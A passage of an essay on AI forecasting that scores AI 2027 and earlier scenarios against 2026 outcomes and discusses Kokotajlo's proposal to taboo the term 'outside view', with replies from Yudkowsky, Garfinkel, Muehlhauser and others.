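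The *AI 2027* team was grading its own work, but Todd puts progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. Its errors went in both directions. Its revenue figure was too low: the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its predicted progress on METR's measure was too fast. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would reach it by then. None did, and no model reached even three hours until April.

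*AI 2027* looks far worse when compared with work inside companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. OpenAI would need nearly seven doublings to close that gap, which would take more than two years at one doubling every four months. So whether the scenario was roughly right depends heavily on whether one scores it by benchmarks and revenue or by the length of the tasks people can hand over to AI at work.

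*AI 2027* isn't a pure test of causal reasoning either, because it also used trends. Nardo (2026) says in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI got much of their advantage from taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. That is mild evidence against using the anti-weirdness heuristic on AI capabilities, although nobody has scored the heuristic directly.

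The same post reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo wrote over a weekend in 2021. He correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and later work as agents. He also got the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024 about right. But he expected a surge in AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and chatbots that changed people's political views. He has since said he was mostly wrong about the propaganda and probably wrong about the political persuasion, and the split did not happen. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake when it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026.

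This pattern makes Garfinkel's reading of Tetlock more plausible than the success of *AI 2027* might suggest. The tournaments asked mainly about politics and international affairs, where Kokotajlo's detailed forecasts also did poorly. His successes were mostly technical, where he had long, steady trends to work with. So Tetlock's warning about elaborate reasoning may hold better for what governments will do about AI than for what the next model will be able to do. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from two scenarios that share an author, and nobody compared their political claims with base rates for the same events.

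### Counting cases and starting from a rule

None of these scorecards covers a forecast about AI that came from counting outcomes in a reference class. The main examples of such forecasts can't be graded yet. Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, the dated version of Hanson's growth pattern pointed to around 2075, and taw gave no deadline.

One of Davidson's base rates, the yearly chance of about 1 in 170 for open conjectures, does allow a rough test. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open at the start of 2025. Applying the base rate to each of them for two years gives

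1 − (169/170)¹² ≈ 7%

as the chance of at least one solution by the end of 2026. That matches Todd's estimate for a slightly different question, and it is much better than the researchers' 2054. Events with a 7% chance happen fairly often, so a single solution wouldn't discredit the base rate.

The other results of 2026 are harder to explain away. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If that means 200, mathematicians working at the old rate would have needed a stock of about 34,000 such problems to solve as many in a year. The base rate described what people could do without this kind of help, and it stopped being a good guide once they had it. Yudkowsky objects to extending trends past a change in their causes, and the same objection applies to reference classes. Nobody seems to have published this base-rate forecast in advance, so the example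 illustrates the problem but isn't a fair test of forecasting accuracy.

Generic priors have even less of a record. The closest thing to one in the tournament is the rule that assumes no change, which uses almost no information about a question except the current state of things. It did well over the 38 questions, but would have failed on the four AI results in the table of probabilities, because all of them involved large changes. Such a rule can have an excellent average score and still miss the events that people consult forecasters about.

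### AI systems as forecasters

People can now also defer to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). By August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest.

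Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though the company admits that the sample is small. It also says that professional forecasters at Metaculus have beaten language models by a large margin in every quarterly competition. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that people should compare new AI systems with fresh human forecasts.

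These contests consist largely of the same sort of short-term questions as Tetlock's. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and says the next task is to learn how this success "decays" on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Deferring to an AI about the future of AI therefore has the same problem as deferring to a superforecaster, because the track record comes from a different kind of question.

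### Forecasts of extinction

One aim of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about humanity's long-term prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks.

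So neither worried nor relaxed participants can claim that the best forecasters agree with them. Forecasters who put the risk from AI below 1% may have good reasons, but this tournament provides no evidence that a person's short-run accuracy makes their estimate of extinction risk more trustworthy.

The result also doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. With 38 questions, many of them related, a participant's score depends a good deal on luck, which makes real relationships look weaker. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as only 0.2. Even a strong correlation would only show what skilled forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right.

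People who predict AI capabilities well may not be good at predicting other things about AI. A person could correctly predict every benchmark score for ten years and still misjudge whether governments will act in time, or whether a very capable system would do what its developers want. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics and public opinion will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that nobody can predict these by extrapolating trends.

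More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

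## Whether to stop using the term, and what to say instead

Someone who says "on the outside view" may be relying on trend lines, superforecasters or counts of old conjectures. These have very different track records on AI, and listeners can't tell from the term which record to check. Kokotajlo thinks people should stop using it. He calls this tabooing the term, after a technique Yudkowsky described in *Taboo Your Words* (2008).

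### Tabooing a word

Yudkowsky took the name from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word, such as "baseball", without using it or obvious clues like "bat" and "pitch". He suggested that people in an argument likewise avoid any word that is causing trouble. For example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If neither may say "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes the air vibrate, and Barry has to say that nobody hears anything. Each can accept what the other says, so they have nothing left to argue about.

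Tabooing a word can also reveal a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if someone asked a group of futurists whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and be pleased that they agreed. But if they had to describe what they expected to see, without words like "computers" or "think", they might describe very different things.

"Outside view" can hide a disagreement in the same way. Two people may agree that, on the outside view, AI won't replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2030, one because she defers to a survey of experts and the other because he has counted mathematical conjectures. A new survey with much earlier dates should change the first person's mind but gives the second no reason to count differently.

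Yudkowsky added the rule that speakers may not switch to a synonym or invent a new word with the same meaning. They have to describe what they would observe, or how the thing works.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a more careful version. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To test for this, they go through three steps:

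1. Bar the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably only about the word.

As a rough test, the new sentence is part of the old dispute if settling it, either way, would settle the old dispute too. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they drop "planet". Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that people couldn't state their disagreement without them, as might happen in a language with only one moral term. "Outside view" is unlikely to be such a term, since people argued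 about forecasts long before psychologists coined it.

### One exchange without the term

Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* opens with a remark that is a real example to test this on. The speaker thought people must use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff because no one has ever seen one, and Kokotajlo thought that was backwards. A reader later defended the remark, interpreting it to mean that the lack of past takeoffs weakens comparisons with other events but weakens detailed models even more.

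Without the term, the speaker would say that nobody has seen a takeoff, so we know too little to model one and should compare it with the most similar past events. Kokotajlo would say that there are no past takeoffs to count and that looser comparisons are a poor substitute, but that a good model can work the first time, as it did for the Moon landing.

Part of the dispute was verbal. Kokotajlo took "outside view" to mean counting past takeoffs, and both sides agree that there are none to count. But they still disagree about whether loose comparisons are more reliable than an untested model when something is new. This remaining disagreement passes Chalmers's test reasonably well. The speaker would stop saying that people must rely on comparisons if he came to trust such models, and if Kokotajlo came to distrust them, he would probably accept the speaker's advice. Hanson and Yudkowsky had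 argued about much the same question. People can look for evidence on it by checking how well anyone predicted earlier technologies from their causes.

### Kokotajlo's ban

Kokotajlo wasn't the first to suggest dropping the words. In 2010, a reader of taw's post on the singularity proposed tabooing both "outside" and "inside", though only for the rest of that discussion, because the words obscured the reasoning people were using and brought in analogies to very different situations. The reader anticipated most of Kokotajlo's complaint.

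Kokotajlo recommended permanently giving up the term "outside view", and asked people to stop saying "inside view" as well. He thought each of the methods had its uses, even the anti-weirdness heuristic, and didn't want people to abandon any of them. The main replacements he suggested are below, with shortened versions of his examples.

| Say this instead | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | There are no good reference classes for AGI, so we should use other methods. |
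| Analogy | I'm torn between comparing AI to a technology and to a new intelligent species. |
| Trend extrapolation | The trend in GPT models' performance is a better guide than the trend in computing power. |
| Multiple models, or "foxy aggregation" | That model is compelling, but I'm giving it only 50% of the weight. |
| Bias correction | Things usually take longer than people expect, so I'm doubling my estimate, though I should look for data. |
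| Deference | I'm going with the markets on this one. |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | This all sounds so strange that I doubt it. |
| Independent impression | I think AGI is far away, but many people I respect disagree. |
| Wild guess | I said 50%, but yesterday I might have said something else. |

He added "analogy" after Yudkowsky complained that people call weak comparisons reference classes. An analogy can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities than a reference class. In these terms, Hanson's projection from three past jumps in growth is probably an analogy combined with a trend extrapolation. That description is fairer than "the outside view" and sounds less authoritative.

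Some of the replacements are nearly as vague as "outside view". Kokotajlo also lists "priors", but passes on a warning that people can say "on priors" just as loosely. He asks them to say whether the prior comes from intuition, a model or a reference class. He also warns that people say "my model is" when they only mean "I think".

The whole list also breaks Yudkowsky's rule against substituting new labels. Someone strictly following his 2008 advice would avoid even "reference class forecasting" and say instead that she looked at how long mathematicians took to settle notable conjectures, and that they settled about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. Kokotajlo's vocabulary is a compromise, quicker to use than a full description and more informative than "outside view".

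### Keeping the term but using it better

Kokotajlo considered asking people to return to the term's original meaning but decided against it. One reader doubted that anyone could stop the term from spreading, because technical phrases usually acquire looser meanings, as the programmers' jargon "pop the stack" did. The reader thought that a campaign for new words might delay this by a few years at best. Kokotajlo agreed that it is hard to police how people use a word, and said this was why he preferred to drop the term altogether. He has a point, since people can notice a banned word without knowing its history, which they would need to know to notice a misuse.

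Returning to the original meaning would also surprise many people who now use the term. Kahneman and Lovallo listed extrapolating trends as part of the inside view, so a forecaster who extends METR's graph would have to call that an inside view instead of an outside view.

A smaller change is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Luke Muehlhauser suggested this in *Model combination and adjustment* (2013), and Michael Aird repeated the suggestion in a comment on Garfinkel's essay about democracy. Garfinkel admitted that he had used "the outside view" in the essay. He thought the most serious problem with the wording was that people talk as if there were only one relevant outside view, and said he would be pretty happy if they just dropped the "the".

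Muehlhauser argued that saying "the outside view" favours one reference class and so makes people overconfident in the answer it gives. He also argued that the phrase can end a conversation, whereas mentioning several outside views leads people to discuss how much weight each deserves. He cited research on gender-neutral language as evidence that small changes of wording affect thought. Years later, a commenter suspected that this research would not replicate, but had not checked. Another replied that such rewordings had still helped them personally.

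A reader who knew some advanced mathematics made a better argument. In one area of number theory, people have to choose an "algebraic closure", a larger system of numbers to work in, and they always write "an algebraic closure". The reader said that, as a result, they never forget that they have to choose one. Another reader wondered how mathematicians manage in languages without articles.

The change would have helped taw and Hanson, who could each have said that he had an outside view of the singularity and then compared their reasons for choosing it. But it doesn't help when a speaker's outside view is really a hunch, because "an outside view" can refer to a hunch just as easily.

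The mildest remedy is to ask people what they mean. Garfinkel said that in his experience speakers usually make this clear by mentioning the trend or experts they have in mind, and that he wouldn't much mind having to ask occasionally. This works in conversation, but readers of a published forecast usually can't ask.

### Combining several models

Muehlhauser also wanted forecasters to stop treating inside and outside views as rivals. He thought outside views work best when the past cases have similar causes to the new one, and inside views work best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases. When neither condition holds, he advised combining several outside views and then adjusting the result for anything else the forecaster knows.

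His example is choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. The visitor has Yelp reviews and a friend's opinion, and she knows that she usually prefers Asian food. She weights each of these by how well it tends to predict her enjoyment, and picks a Thai restaurant. Then somebody gives her a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. Her three sources don't reflect this, so she adjusts her forecast and decides not to go yet.

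Muehlhauser calls all three sources outside views, but using the reviews and Jade's opinion is deference, while the preference for Asian food is a base rate from the visitor's own meals. The difference affects how much weight the sources should get. If Jade chose her favourites by reading Yelp, the visitor should give the reviews and her opinion less combined weight than if she had found the restaurants herself. So even someone who follows Muehlhauser's advice has to know which kinds of evidence they are combining.

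There is also a technical reason why he wrote "combination" and not "averaging". Suppose one model predicts that a train will be 4 minutes late each day, another predicts 10 minutes, and the train is usually 6 minutes late. The standard Bayesian method of averaging assumes that exactly one model is right. As the days pass, it shifts nearly all the weight to the first model, because 4 is closer to 6. A method that compares mixtures of models can instead settle on two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second, which gives the right answer:

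⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 10 = 6.

No single comparison for AI is likely to be exactly right, which is a reason to keep several. But the train forecaster learns from daily results how much weight to give each comparison. There is no series of AGI arrivals to learn from, so the weights for AI still come mostly from judgment, which was one of Kokotajlo's complaints about mixing "inside" and "outside" numbers.

The adjustment step can matter a lot. Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view was about the speed of individual computer processors, which stopped rising steadily around 2004. The trend had lasted for decades, but people who understood chips could see problems with power use and heat. One reader asked whether anyone had predicted the change or whether it only looked obvious afterwards.

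A researcher on a related project later reviewed the semiconductor industry's forecasting reports and described the findings in the discussion of *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The reports had identified the main obstacles well in advance and warned that progress might stall between about 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had said that it would. Even engineers who knew what might break the trend kept extending it. Editions from 2001 to 2005 still gave figures for future speeds that were far too optimistic, although the industry described these as targets.

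Tetlock's procedure, as Kokotajlo summarises it, doesn't cleanly separate the inside and outside views either. Forecasters first break a question into parts, then look for base rates for the parts, adjust those rates, and repeat this from other perspectives before combining the results. Kokotajlo notes that the first step already requires thinking about how the problem works.

### Objections to the ban

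Yudkowsky agreed that people abuse "outside view", but predicted that anyone who followed Kokotajlo's advice would call the same thing "reference class forecasting". They would still pick a class that gave the answer they wanted and claim the authority of Tetlock's superforecasters. Kokotajlo replied that the new name would make bad reasoning easier to spot, because it would prompt listeners to ask which class the speaker had chosen and why it was the best one.

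The 2010 discussion of taw's post provides some evidence on whether the more specific term "reference class" helps, because taw used it throughout. He put cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, in the class of things that promise eternal life, none of which had worked. Readers questioned that choice, as Kokotajlo would expect. One suggested the class of technologies that reverse what was once considered irreversible death, such as CPR and heart transplants. Another proposed a different rival class. So the more specific term led readers to ask whether the class was the right one, but it didn't stop taw from choosing a convenient class or help anyone agree on a better one.

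A reviewer in LessWrong's 2021 Review liked the post but objected to the word "permanently". According to the reviewer, people taboo a word to remember why they wanted the concept and to see whether breaking it down helps them reason, and then they can go back to using the word. The reviewer added that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", and nobody concludes that we should give up those words. The reviewer preferred that people consider what they mean by "outside view" and ask others what they mean.

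The reviewer is right about the technique. Yudkowsky presented it as a way out of difficulties in an argument, and *Rationalist Taboo*, a LessWrong page on the method, calls it a technique "for fighting muddles in discussions". But people sometimes have good reason to stop using a word permanently, as doctors did with "hysteria", and the reviewer accepted that enough misuse can make a term do more harm than good. Whether to drop "outside view" depends on how often it confuses people and how often it saves them time.

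Nobody has good figures on whether the slogan "taboo the outside view" has helped or harmed conversations. The reviewer recalled that it had tended to make them worse. Kokotajlo said that other people had reported the opposite, and that ideally someone would poll the community. He asked for examples, as did another participant, who had never seen anyone use the slogan. Somebody asked when it would be better to say "outside view" than something more specific. Kokotajlo replied that the broad term would save time if it named a useful category and people agreed on what it meant, but he doubted both.

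Garfinkel made a different objection, that banning the term was a "linguistic solution to a methodological disagreement". He thought that if people rely too much on outside views, critics should say so directly. He expected the term's good reputation to fade on its own if people became convinced that it was unearned. Kokotajlo replied that he objected only to lumping the methods together, and that he would have written a very different post if he had thought the methods on the "outside" list were overrated.

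Much of this dispute disappears under Chalmers's test. Without the term, both men support using reference classes, and both think that someone who relies on an expert survey should justify deferring to those particular experts. Kokotajlo wondered whether they were talking past each other. They still disagree about whether intellectuals neglect most of the methods on the list, and about how often the shared name misleads listeners. Both questions are about people's habits, and the only evidence either man offered was his own experience.

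Chalmers also says that arguing over a word can matter in practice when the word carries approval or blame, as "torture" does. "Outside view" carries approval, so deciding what counts as an outside view affects which forecasts people trust, even if everyone knows how the forecaster arrived at them.

### What people say now

The ban has not caught on widely, but people still cite it. In 2026, two LessWrong posts and two comments linked to *Taboo "Outside View"*. One post was Harms's *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, and the other attacked a different piece of shorthand, p(doom). Some critics evidently remember the proposal, but we can't tell from the links how many people use the term without having heard of it. Even sympathetic readers can be slow to change their habits. The reader who found rewordings like Muehlhauser's helpful admitted to not having been at all diligent about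 saying "an outside view".

The clearest example of avoiding the term comes from Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) links to his proposal and gives each forecasting method its own name.

| Method | What it pointed to in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trusting experts | AGI in 2047 or 2116 in a 2023 survey, depending on the definition; an even chance by 2030 on forecasting sites |
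| Extrapolating revenue | AI companies earning $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 |
| Extrapolating computing power, using the brain as a guide | AGI in the late 2020s according to forecasts from about 2000; 2050 according to Cotra's 2020 model |
| Extrapolating benchmark scores | AI that outperforms the best human coders in 2032, in the group's new model |

The group has since moved to much earlier dates. But the labels solve one of Kokotajlo's original puzzles, which was that people called Cotra's model both an inside view and an outside view. The labels instead describe what the model extrapolates and what it compares AI with.

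Kokotajlo still needed a way to say that the group's model was more detailed than the others. He called it "in-the-weeds / gearsy", adding that some people might say "inside-viewy" but he disliked that term. "Gearsy" comes from "gears-level model", the first item on his 2021 list of things people call inside views. He also wrote that forecasters should use such a model only after asking simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts believe in it. This somewhat supports the view that "inside view" and "outside view" described a real difference.

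Lifland showed how to report an adjustment that many people would have described as "taking the outside view". His version of the model gave a median date of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He said he had similarly moved the date from the group's previous model from December 2028 to 2030, and that the later date now looked more accurate. By November 2026 he and his colleagues thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human researchers during 2027, so by their own estimate the second correction went in the wrong direction. Because he reported the size of the correction and his reasons for it, readers can tell which part of the forecast was wrong.
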